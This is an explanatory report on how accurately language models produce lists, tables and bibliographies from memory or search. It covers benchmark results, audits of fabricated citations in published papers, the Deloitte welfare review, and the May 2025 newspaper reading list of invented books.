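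More popular tables scored better on both entries and details. The researchers measured popularity by the monthly views of the Wikipedia page containing the table. The average was 8,449 views, and the page with Tiedtke's results had about 500. This finding fits the argument that models err most on facts that appear on few pages. However, the researchers looked at one property at a time and had only 100 tables, so it is hard to tell whether a long table scored badly because of its length or because few people had written about its subject.

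### A newer test with GPT-4.1

In *RelationalFactQA*, the closest repeat with newer models, Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025) put 696 questions to nine models. The average answer was a table of 27 rows and five columns. After each answer, they asked for more rows until the model had none to add. The best model, GPT-4.1, reproduced 24.7% of the reference rows completely. Its cell score was 65.4%, but that score ignores which row a value is in, so a film list would lose no points for having every runtime beside the wrong film.

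Rows must have failed mostly because of errors such as a wrong name or a missing entry, rather than strict matching, because this test accepts numbers within 10% of the right one. That tolerance is far too wide for years, which the researchers stored as plain numbers, so any year from 1778 to 2172 would pass for 1975.

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.845 (the mean of its cell and row scores) on the ten questions that asked for a complete table with no conditions, but only 0.39 on questions with a numerical condition. Ten questions is a small sample, but the gap is plausible because a numerical condition requires the model to recall more facts correctly. To list the films an actor made between 1983 and 2013, for example, it has to know when each film was made, and a wrong year can make it leave out a film even if the user didn't ask for the years.

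Satriani and colleagues argue that models often make mistakes in a table about facts they can state correctly when asked separately. When the researchers asked for American counties and their states, the results were nearly perfect, but errors appeared when they also asked for the counties' areas. The model listed Maricopa County at 8,500 square miles in the table but gave the correct figure, 9,224, when asked about it separately. That error is less than 8%, small enough to count as correct under the test's own rule. As the researchers raised the number of columns from one to fifty, accuracy on the state fell from 100% to 20%.

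If this were the usual cause of errors, the cell-by-cell method should have done best in WikiTabGen, since it asks for every fact separately, but it did slightly worse than the row-by-row method. The most likely explanation is that the two teams asked for different kinds of facts. The area of a large county is on many web pages, while a long jumper's position at a junior championship is on very few. Asking for a fact separately can help only if the model learned it in training. A film list also has far fewer than fifty columns.

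*TeleTables* (2026) tested 20 models with downloadable weights on 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in mobile-network standards. No general-purpose model got more than 40.6% right from memory, but such models reached 85–92% with the table in the prompt. This shows that they could read the tables but had not memorized their contents.

The newer results also complicate the findings on numbers and popularity. Small models in RelationalFactQA did much worse on numbers than on names and categories, but GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both (0.511 and 0.515). The generous tolerance must have helped with the numbers. Satriani and colleagues say in a footnote that popularity made no difference, but they give no figures, and WikiTabGen's finding is better documented. They also deliberately chose subjects that a model was likely to know, so there may have been few obscure ones to compare.

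### A knowledge base drawn from a model's memory

GPTKB, a knowledge base built entirely from a language model's answers, seems to contradict these poor results. Researchers start with one subject and ask the model for facts about it as *triples*, such as Vienna – currency – euro. Every person, place or thing in the answers becomes a new subject, and the process repeats. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and collected 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects from GPT-4.1, for about $14,000.

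About 75% of the triples were correct in both a manual check of 100 and an automated check of 1,000. The manual check found 14% incorrect and the automated one 19.5%. The rest could not be judged, mostly because their meaning was unclear. Also, 11.3% of the subjects could not be verified, and some of those may not exist. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, gives an example in which most of the entry on the cartoonist Jorge Cham is correct but the spouse is made up.

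The latest version, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), does considerably better. It contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects. People checked 200 of the triples against the web and found 94.5% true and 2% false, with the rest undecided. One change was to give every subject a description and include it in each request to the model for more facts. Earlier versions identified subjects by name alone, so facts about the city of Munich could end up in the same entry as facts about the film *Munich*.

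The descriptions also matter to whoever checks the facts. An automated judge given the descriptions rated 92.8% of a sample of facts true and 0.5% false. Without them, it rated 80% true and 7.7% false. A checker who has only a name may therefore reject correct facts. A checker could also accept wrong ones, as with the film *Trucker*, where a search for the title would have confirmed facts about the wrong film.

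The facts a model recalled for GPTKB were 94.5% correct, while GPT-4 got fewer than a quarter of the details right in WikiTabGen. GPT-4's age and the strict matching account for some of the difference, but the main reason is probably that the model chooses which facts to give in GPTKB. It can describe a film by its director and country and never mention the runtime. When a person asks for a list, they choose the columns, and the model has to produce a runtime for every film whether it knows one or not. GPTKB 2.0 contains 23,376 films, and its accuracy does not indicate how many of them have a year and a runtime.

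### Single questions and the option to decline

The best evidence on the newest models comes from tests made up of short questions with one answer, which cover facts much like film years and runtimes. SimpleQA was the standard test, and Gemini 3 Pro got about 71% of it right in the trial by Kalai and colleagues. But some of the test's reference answers were wrong, and it had too many questions on certain topics. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a corrected selection of 1,000 of those questions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test based on what people actually ask, and every answer has to be in Wikipedia.

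AA-Omniscience is harder. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 specialist questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering, with the help of an automated question writer. One example, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, asks in which year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The prompt tells the model that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. The main score is

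100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions,

so a model that declines every question gets zero. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. By autumn 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard from the company behind the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54.

The leaderboard also gives a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model with a rate of 69% may therefore be wrong on only 22% of all questions. The table below converts the published figures into shares of all questions. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from an early 2026 article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

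| Model | Date of result | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | early 2026 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | autumn 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | autumn 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to 101%.) The autumn results come from a revised set of questions, which now number 3,000 according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the models' progress since 2025 is real.

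Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 4 Carbon answer about the same number of questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon declines to answer most of the questions that Gemini 3 Pro Preview would have answered wrongly. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than either, but it guesses much more often than Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable attempted 93.4% of the questions.

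For a list of 100 equally difficult cells, Gemini 4 Carbon would leave about 37 without a full answer and get 5 wrong, while Fable 5.1 would leave about 10 and get 22 wrong. Carbon's list would be much better for someone who looks up only the gaps, because fewer errors would remain. Someone who checks every cell would have less to fix in Fable's list, about 32 cells rather than 42.

Some models decline to answer far more often than others. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models know about the subjects in a knowledge graph, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions and GPT-5-mini 49.7%. Two small models in the same test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and Llama on 30%, because Gemma hardly ever declined. A model's willingness to decline is therefore largely separate from how much it knows. Artificial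 Analysis (2026) finds a strong relationship between size and knowledge among models with downloadable weights. This fits Guo and Li's argument about limited memory, and it makes a small model a poor choice for a closed-book list.

Models from late 2026 would surely score well above 19.6% on WikiTabGen, but it is harder to predict whether they would leave a cell empty when they don't know its value. AA-Omniscience presents one question at a time and explicitly invites the model to say it doesn't know. A request for a table normally does neither, and a model that declines to date a phrase of Paul Redding's may still put a number in every row of a runtime column.

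## Bibliographies written by chatbots

A bibliography is also a table, in which each reference is an entry and its authors, title, journal, year, pages and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) are its attributes. Someone who asks a chatbot for the literature on a subject usually leaves the choice of works to the model, so the model can invent entries as well as get their details wrong. The first counts date from 2023. Walters and Wilder (2023) looked up 636 references for *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist.

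### What "more than half" means

A later study drew headlines such as Tech.co's *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time* (2025). In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025 and asked for at least 20 references in each. There was one general review and one on digital treatments for each of three disorders: depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance. The researchers searched several databases for every reference and, if they found nothing, checked the journal issue where it was supposed to be.

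| Disorder | References | Fabricated | Real, with errors | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |
| All | 176 | 35 (20%) | 64 (36%) | 77 (44%) |

The headline combines the fabricated references with the real ones that contain errors, for a total of 99 out of 176, or 56%. Only one reference in five was fabricated, and Tech.co explains the combined count in its text. The study's abstract puts the combined share at "nearly two-thirds", apparently by adding 19.9% of all references to 45.4% of the real ones, even though these are percentages of different totals. The abstract also gives 20 correct references out of 34 for body dysmorphic disorder, while the results section gives 10.

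Among the real works, the DOI was wrong most often (38%), followed by the volume and page numbers (30% each), the issue number (28%) and the year (23%). GPT-4o got the authors wrong in 15%. Of the real references, 55% were fully correct, whereas about 10% would have been if errors in the eight attributes were independent. The errors therefore cluster in certain references, much as they clustered in certain titles in Gracenote's test.

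People have written far more about depression than about the other two disorders, so the differences between topics fit the argument that models err most on rare facts. Asking for a narrower review had no consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o fabricated 46% of the references in the specialized review and 17% in the general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher rate. Each figure comes from a single review, and a second attempt could have turned out quite differently. The statistical tests also treat references in the same review as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

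*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) collected far more references, over 330,000, by asking 13 models for computer science literature. The share with no matching title ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 51%. It also rose with the publication year the model gave, from 28% for works dated 2000 to 99% for works dated 2025. Linardon and colleagues had asked for works from the last ten years where possible, as researchers often do, which steers a model towards the literature it is least able to cite accurately.

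### How a false reference is put together

References have a fixed form, and a model that has learned from millions of them can fill in each part with something typical of the field. Xu and colleagues describe the results as combinations of real authors, plausible titles and prestigious journals or conferences. Their prompt included a few example papers, and most of the references on artificial intelligence that Grok 4 returned combined pieces of those examples.

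The real researchers named in invented references tend to be prominent. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the authors named in references that had no matching publication. These authors were less likely than usual to be real people, but those who were real had published 69% more than the authors in comparable genuine references. A well-known name therefore gives readers little reason to trust a reference more.

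Anyone can open a reference's DOI, but a working DOI doesn't prove that the reference is real. Of the 35 references that GPT-4o fabricated for Linardon and colleagues, 33 had a DOI. Twelve of these DOIs led nowhere, and 21 opened a real article on a different subject.

The way publishers form DOIs helps explain this. A DOI has a prefix for the organization that registers it, usually a publisher, and a suffix that the publisher chooses. In the DOI of Linardon and colleagues' own article, the prefix 10.2196 stands for JMIR Publications, and the suffix is 80371. A model can easily learn the prefix, because it is the same for all of the publisher's articles. The suffix is arbitrary and so hard to predict, and a wrong guess may belong to another article. Numbers on the preprint server arXiv are even easier to hit by accident. They consist of the year, the month and a running number, so almost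 any number up to the month's total opens a real paper.

A wrong DOI does not prove that a work is invented. GPT-4o gave wrong DOIs for 51 real works and 33 fabricated ones. A reader can check a reference by comparing its title with the one on the page the DOI opens, and searching for the cited title if they differ.

One reference collected in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) shows how many fields of a citation can pass a quick check. A paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks", a work that does not exist.

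- **Authors.** The reference names Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song and Zhilin Zhang. The first three are well-known AI researchers. "Daniel Song" may be a distortion of Dawn Song, who has often written with Hendrycks.
- **Title.** EFL is a real method, short for "Entailment as Few-Shot Learner", which Sinong Wang and colleagues proposed in 2021. Someone who searches for "EFL" and "few-shot learning" will find that paper and may take it for the one cited.
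- **Year.** The reference gives 2021, which is right for the real EFL paper and also agrees with the identifier.
- **Identifier.** The arXiv number works, but it opens a survey of prompting methods by Pengfei Liu and colleagues.

Each part has some connection to a real person or paper, but the parts do not belong together. The row for *Heel* similarly combined the right year with another title's cast, although that film does exist.

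Ansari sorted 100 such references that GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, had found in 53 papers from the conference. Ansari judged 66 to be entirely invented and 27 to mix real and false details. One of the mixed references names nine power engineers who published a paper together in 2020, but under a different title and in a different journal. Checking only the authors and year would probably miss many false references, although these counts depend on one person's judgement and the categories overlap.

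Some false references can be traced to earlier sources. Ansari found that one of the invented titles had already appeared in the first version of another preprint, so a model may have learned it there. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite a real method, AugMix, under the same wrong title. They traced the mistake to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that many AI conferences use for peer review, so people could have spread it without using a chatbot. Google Scholar also creates entries for some works based only on other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these that match no real publication. A search result is therefore weak evidence that a work exists unless it leads to the work itself or to the publisher's page.

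### References from models that can search

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search switched on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic data. The test covers only the details of each reference, because the models did not have to choose the works.

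The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but they got every field right in only 50.9% of the references. Most of the faulty fields were missing (10.1% of all fields) rather than wrong or partly wrong (6.3%). More than half of that 6.3% were partial matches, such as a title with slightly different formatting. Only 2.8% of all fields held an invented value or one from another paper. For someone checking the list, this is a much better result than it would seem from the 50.9%, because missing fields are easy to see.

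The prompt contained the title, yet the models scored only 80.6% on the title field, mostly because of small differences in form. The 91.1% score for the author field is too high, because the scoring program compared only the first author's surname, which was also in the prompt. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all the surnames to match, the score fell by about 11 percentage points, partly because the models had cut author lists short.

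Search did not make up for what the models had not memorized. They got 92.7% of the fields right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although they searched almost every time. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 67.0% for the year and from 93.2% to 41.4% for page numbers. Rao and Callison-Burch think the models often find the right paper but write its details from memory instead of copying them, though they acknowledge that they can't see where a model got a given value. Gaps in search engines' indexing of the newest papers may also explain part of the drop, but much of the information must have been available to a model that searched well, because Gemini still got 83.4% of the fields right for these papers, while GPT-5 and Claude got 57% and 55%.

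When the researchers had the model correct each reference against the paper's record in a bibliographic database, the share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors into fewer than 1% of the fields that had been right. However, the lookup seems to have started from the web address or DOI in the test's own data, which someone with only a title would first need to find. When GPT-5 and Claude had to find the identifier themselves, about 70% of their references were fully correct, up from 46% for GPT-5 and 53% for Claude.

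None of this measures how often a model with search invents works when it chooses the literature itself. Xu and colleagues tested this and found that search made no consistent difference. But they reached the models through an intermediary service and warn that its search setting may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

### False references in published papers

Authors, reviewers and editors can all remove a false reference before publication, but several audits from 2026 counted those that got through. The largest one to identify individual references appeared in The Lancet in May. For that audit, Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Their program compared each reference with the record behind its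 identifier, which is how one would catch the false EFL paper. If the two disagreed, the program searched four databases for the work.

The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers put the program's precision at 91%, so roughly 360 may be false alarms. Practical Neurology notes that they did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed. The audit also left out about 28 million references, because it covered only those with an identifier it could look up.

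Zhao and colleagues arrive at a much higher number. They searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, from three preprint collections and the journal archive PubMed Central. Some titles always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as normal and attributed the increase since then to language models. By August 2025 this excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, which holds mainly social science and law. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for 2025. The method does not classify individual references, so it has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense.

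The two estimates are far apart even for the same archive. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample from PubMed Central average about 51 references, so their rate for August 2025 is roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 at the end of that year. Their audit must have missed many, because it could not detect fabricated references without identifiers. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would be too high if anything else had made references harder to match since 2022, such as databases that lag behind the newest publications. The true number is probably in between.

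Both teams saw the steepest increase begin in mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT came out. Topaz and colleagues point to the months that journals take to publish a paper. That can't fully explain the delay, because Zhao and colleagues found the same timing in preprints, which appear within days. They suggest that AI search and research assistants, which arrived later, played a part. If so, search may have added to the problem by encouraging people to let a model find their references.

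Xu and colleagues' audit shows how much work it takes to confirm such cases. Their program checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants then spent about a month checking these by hand. They found 1,301 real publications and 490 websites or other non-academic sources, so 71% of the flags were false alarms. The remaining 739 were 603 works that nobody could trace and 136 real works with wrong details.

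Even before ChatGPT, almost 1% of the papers contained at least one such reference. The share stayed at about that level until 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Chatbots can't have caused the early cases, which Xu and colleagues attribute to carelessness and to documents that were never public. They also checked 400 of the references that the program had passed and found them all valid, but that is a small sample for a rare fault. If 0.5% of the passed references were invalid, the program would have missed about 11,000, and a sample of 400 would still have about a one in seven chance of containing none of them.

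Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a September audit of computing education research, used a deliberately strict definition. Its program failed to link 904 references to the field's journals and conferences, and a second database had no matching title for 239 of them. But the researchers counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches failed to find it and some of its details were demonstrably false.

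Once a false reference is in a manuscript, it tends to stay there. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and estimate that 85% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the Lancet audit had flagged remained uncorrected.

### The Deloitte report

False references have also appeared in work commissioned by governments. In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the computer system that penalizes jobseekers on welfare if they miss their obligations. The department was paying the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law at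 the same university. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

In October the department published a corrected version, which removed the false references and disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid part of its fee, A$98,000 according to Ansari. The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. If that is true, it is unclear what the false references had been supporting.

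The book had the usual mixture of a real name and an invented title. Rudge could doubt it without a database because he knew the title lay outside Crawford's field. A reader who knew only that Crawford was a law professor would not have had that reason to look the book up.

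## The newspaper reading list of May 2025

Two months before the Deloitte report came out, two American newspapers recommended ten books that do not exist. The books appeared in *Heat Index*, a supplement with more than 50 pages of summer tips, which the Philadelphia Inquirer ran on May 15, 2025, and the Chicago Sun-Times on May 18. Neither newsroom wrote or edited it. Both papers got it from King Features, a company owned by the publisher Hearst that sells the same material to many newspapers. A freelance writer for King Features, Marco Buscaglia, had asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and did not check them.

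### Ten invented books by real authors

The "Summer reading list for 2025" had 15 books by 15 authors. All the authors are real, but ten of the books do not exist, according to a Reddit post reproduced by Crooks and Liars (2025). The table lists each of the ten beside a real novel by the same author.

| Author | Invented book | Real novel |
|---|---|---|
| Isabel Allende | *Tidewater Dreams* | *The House of the Spirits* |
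| Andy Weir | *The Last Algorithm* | *The Martian* |
| Min Jin Lee | *Nightshade Market* | *Pachinko* |
| Percival Everett | *The Rainmakers* | *James* |
| Taylor Jenkins Reid | *The Collector's Piece* | *The Seven Husbands of Evelyn Hugo* |
| Brit Bennett | *Hurricane Season* | *The Vanishing Half* |
| Rumaan Alam | *The Longest Day* | *Leave the World Behind* |
| Rebecca Makkai | *Boiling Point* | *The Great Believers* |
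| Maggie O'Farrell | *Migrations* | *Hamnet* |
| Delia Owens | *Salt and Honey* | *Where the Crawdads Sing* |

The invented plots suit their supposed authors. Allende made her name with a family saga full of magical events, and the list gave her another "multigenerational saga", this time about rising sea levels. Weir got a "science-driven thriller" about a programmer who discovers that an AI system has become conscious. Lee's *Pachinko* follows a Korean family in Japan that makes its living from gambling parlours, and the novel invented for her was set in Seoul's underground economy. A language model asked for a new book by a known author tends to produce something typical of that author, as chatbots also do when they invent references. Knowing these writers well might even have made the descriptions more convincing to an editor.

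A careless search could also have confirmed some of the books. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, the first news report on the list, noted that some of the titles belong to other authors. Fernanda Melchor wrote a novel called *Hurricane Season*, Charlotte McConaghy wrote one called *Migrations*, and *The Longest Day* is Cornelius Ryan's history of D-Day. A search by title alone would therefore have found at least three of the ten, and a search by author alone would have found a real novelist every time. To find the error, a reader has to check the title and author together.

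The five real books were Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*, Jess Walter's *Beautiful Ruins*, Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine*, André Aciman's *Call Me by Your Name* and Ian McEwan's *Atonement*. CBS News pointed out that they were the last five on the list and that none of them was new. If the real and invented books had been in random order, the chance of all five real ones coming last would have been 1 in 3,003, so the two groups probably arose in different ways. One plausible explanation is that the first ten were supposed to be recent. A model's training data contains little about books that came out after it was collected, whereas people have been writing about *Bonjour Tristesse* since 1954. Allende and Reid did have new novels that summer, *My Name Is Emilia del Valle* and *Atmosphere*, but the list included neither.

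### Errors on other pages

Other pages besides the reading list were also faulty. An article on hammocks quoted Jennifer Campos, whom it called a professor of leisure studies at the University of Colorado, from a 2023 paper in the *Journal of Contemporary Ethnography*. 404 Media found no such paper, and the only Jennifer Campos on the university's website was a former student who works in advertising. Another article quoted Catherine Furst, whom it called a food anthropologist at Cornell University. *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (Beres and Warzel, 2025) reports that, according to a Cornell spokesperson, she does not work there. She does not seem to exist.

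Other quotations were attributed to real people. The supplement described Mark Ellison as a coordinator for Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Ellison works in that region, but for a company he founded, and he told Beres and Warzel that he had never worked for the park service or spoken to Buscaglia. He had once written about hammocks for North Carolina's tourism board, which he thought might be how his name came up. Someone who searched for "Mark Ellison" and "hammocks" could have found that article and assumed the quotation was genuine.

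The Sun-Times later reviewed the whole supplement and found further errors. According to Ground News' *Special section with fake book list plagued with additional errors* (2025), the paper's account of that review opens with a quotation from the chef Alice Waters about cooking without an oven. The supplement credited the quotation to an interview in *Food & Wine*, and the magazine did interview Waters in 2023. An editor checking a quotation like that has to read the interview, not just confirm that it exists.

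### What is known about the use of AI

Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that he had used ChatGPT for the reading list. He told the Sun-Times that he "just kind of republished" what the program gave him (quoted in Zorn, *Artificial Ignorance*, 2025). King Features confirmed that he had used AI and said that he had not disclosed it.

The evidence that a model wrote parts of the other pages is weaker. Buscaglia acknowledged using AI for other stories and could not guarantee that he had fully checked them, but nobody has established which passages came from a model. Reporters inferred AI use from the style and from experts they could not trace. This is reasonable given what he admitted, but writers can also invent quotations without AI.

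It is also unclear how ChatGPT produced the list. Neither the prompt nor the version of the model seems to be public. The Sun-Times wrote that the freelancer had used "an AI agent", which might mean a program that searched the web, but people use that term loosely. The errors make it seem more likely that the model answered from memory, because a search for the summer's new novels should have turned up at least some real ones.

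Ten of the 15 books were invented, but this 67% fabrication rate is weak evidence of how often chatbots get such lists wrong. The list became news only because it was so bad. The ten errors also probably share a cause, which makes them closer to one observation than to ten. In the test by Linardon and colleagues a month later, GPT-4o invented only one in five references. Recall can't be calculated for the newspaper's list because there is no complete list of good summer books.

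### From the writer to the newspapers

The incident is better evidence about publishing, because people at several points in the chain have described what they did. Buscaglia, who had the first chance to check, told 404 Media that he always checks such material but had not done so this time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) reports that he compiled the package in February, three months before it appeared. He did his freelance work late at night, after a day job that included proofreading, and told Beres and Warzel that he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words.

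Checking all 15 books would have taken about 35 minutes, assuming one minute to search a library catalogue for each title and author, and two more minutes for each of the ten that did not turn up. Those ten would have needed a second check, for instance on the publisher's website, because catalogues can lag behind new releases. These times are estimates, but a full check could hardly have taken more than an hour.

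Checking just a few of the 15 titles would very probably have exposed the problem. Two titles picked at random had a 90% chance of including at least one invented book, and three had a 98% chance. Checking from the top would have exposed it immediately, because the first entry, *Tidewater Dreams*, was invented. Such small checks would have worked this well only because so much of the list was false. If only one of the 15 books had been invented, a random check of three would have missed it four times out of five.

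King Features could have made that check once on behalf of every paper that used the supplement. Buscaglia said that he had submitted a first draft and that the company apparently accepted it without substantive changes. King Features did not respond to questions from Beres and Warzel. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, found it unclear who at the company was responsible for editing Buscaglia's work. An editor may have read the pages for style and length without looking up any books. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create material, but it appears to have relied on writers to follow the policy or to say when they had not.

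The Sun-Times circulation department chose the supplement and put it into the paper. Victor Lim, a spokesman for the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*) that the company had not historically reviewed inserts from the syndicator King Features. It had wrongly assumed that King Features had its own editorial process. Melissa Bell, Chicago Public Media's chief executive, gave a similar account in a public letter, which Mariotti (2025), a former Sun-Times columnist, quotes at length. The department trusted King Features to meet the paper's standards, did not show the pages to any editor, and sent them out under the Sun-Times banner without mentioning the syndicator. Bell wrote that the department had been trying to keep the paper's finances stable.

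Such inserts bring in money. Zorn found in the fine print that Sun-Times subscribers could pay at least $3 extra for each of up to 11 "premium editions" a year, including *Heat Index*. The extra $3 from a dozen subscribers would have paid someone to spend half an hour on the reading list.

Many commentators blamed newsroom cuts, but staff buyouts at the Sun-Times do not explain why no editor read the supplement. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* reports that the paper had announced two months earlier that 20% of its staff had accepted buyouts. By Lim's account, no editor would have read the supplement before the buyouts either. Shrinking budgets may well explain why newspapers buy ready-made supplements and why freelancers take on too much work.

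The Inquirer was in much the same position. Its name was on the cover, but its newsroom had no part in the supplement. The paper had bought comics, puzzles and other material from King Features for more than 40 years with no reported trouble, so it had little reason to start checking. But supplying comics and puzzles without trouble is poor evidence that a company checks book titles.

Readers finally found the errors. A book podcaster named Tina posted about the list on Threads, and by Tuesday, May 20, it had spread widely on Bluesky. The writer Dan Sinker, quoted in Belshaw's *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, took the two-day delay as a sign that readers did not care either. The delay was five days counting from the Inquirer's edition. Sinker's conclusion seems too harsh, because some readers may have had doubts without posting about them. One commenter on the Illinois politics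 blog Capitol Fax had thought on Sunday evening that the writing sounded like AI, but wasn't sure they could tell the difference.

Nobody is known to have checked the list before it was printed, so the incident can't show how well people detect false entries when they look for them. Researchers have measured this in experiments.

### Corrections and new rules

Both newspapers removed the supplement from their digital editions. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, who accepted full responsibility and wrote on Facebook that he doubted his career would recover. No report names anyone at King Features or the newspapers who lost a job over it. King Features first told the Inquirer that a "handful" of publications had used the supplement, but two days later Bauder reported that the company said only these two newspapers had.

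404 Media's report on the list shortened the title of Allende's supposed novel to *Tidewater*, and the Inquirer's article repeated the error, although the Inquirer had printed the list itself. The error was harmless, but like the larger failure, it happened because one publication relied on another for a detail it could have looked up.

*Sun-Times in AI flap* (Miller, 2025) reproduces the planned measures that the Sun-Times published on the day the story broke. The newspaper would not charge subscribers for the supplement. It would hold licensed editorial content to the same standards as its own, label such content clearly, and review its relationship with King Features. Lim added that the new policy would require the newspaper's own editors to oversee such material. The Inquirer announced only that it was looking for ways to improve its vetting.

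Editorial oversight is the most useful of these changes because it adds a check where there had been none. Labels show readers who produced a page but do not make the page more accurate. Even with this oversight, an editor who only read the list for sense could have approved all ten invented books, because the published measures do not require anyone to look up every title. A ban on AI would not be enough either. King Features and the Inquirer each had a policy that the supplement broke, and neither company discovered this until readers complained.

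## Filling tables by searching the web

The newspaper list probably came from a model's memory. A search agent can instead look up every entry and value, so its lists should be better. In the most recent tests, the best agents find nearly all the entries of a short list but still get something wrong in almost half the rows.

Most of the evidence comes from two tests. Wong and colleagues at ByteDance built WideSearch in 2025, and Jeong followed with Ko-WideSearch in June 2026.

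### A list of 533 concerts

WideSearch has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, based on questions from real users. Wong and colleagues dropped any question that a model could answer completely from memory, and any that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. They then timed people on 100 of the tasks, which took an average of 2.33 hours and 44 web pages each.

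One task asks for the date, name, country, city and venue of every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025. The reference list has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. Each of these facts is easy to find, but the task is difficult because there are so many.

The scoring program pairs rows by date, so a concert with the wrong date loses all five of its cells. A language model checks whether the cities and venues match the reference list in meaning, but the concert's name and country have to match exactly. If this rule is applied literally, an agent that wrote "Eras Tour" instead of "The Eras Tour" would get the name wrong for all 149 concerts of that tour. It would lose 28% of the rows but less than 6% of the cells because of a trivial difference.

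The scoring seems mostly sound. Wong and colleagues had experts mark 200 answers by hand, and the program's marks matched theirs 98% of the time. Still, if the marks differ on 2% of cells, this could affect up to a tenth of the rows in a five-column table.

### The first results

Wong and colleagues gave each model a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. They tested the models as single agents and as teams, and also tested three commercial chatbots with their built-in web search. A team of agents running OpenAI's o3 had the highest table success, 5.1%. A team running Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest row score, 38.5%, and cell score, 62.2%. Newer models do much better.

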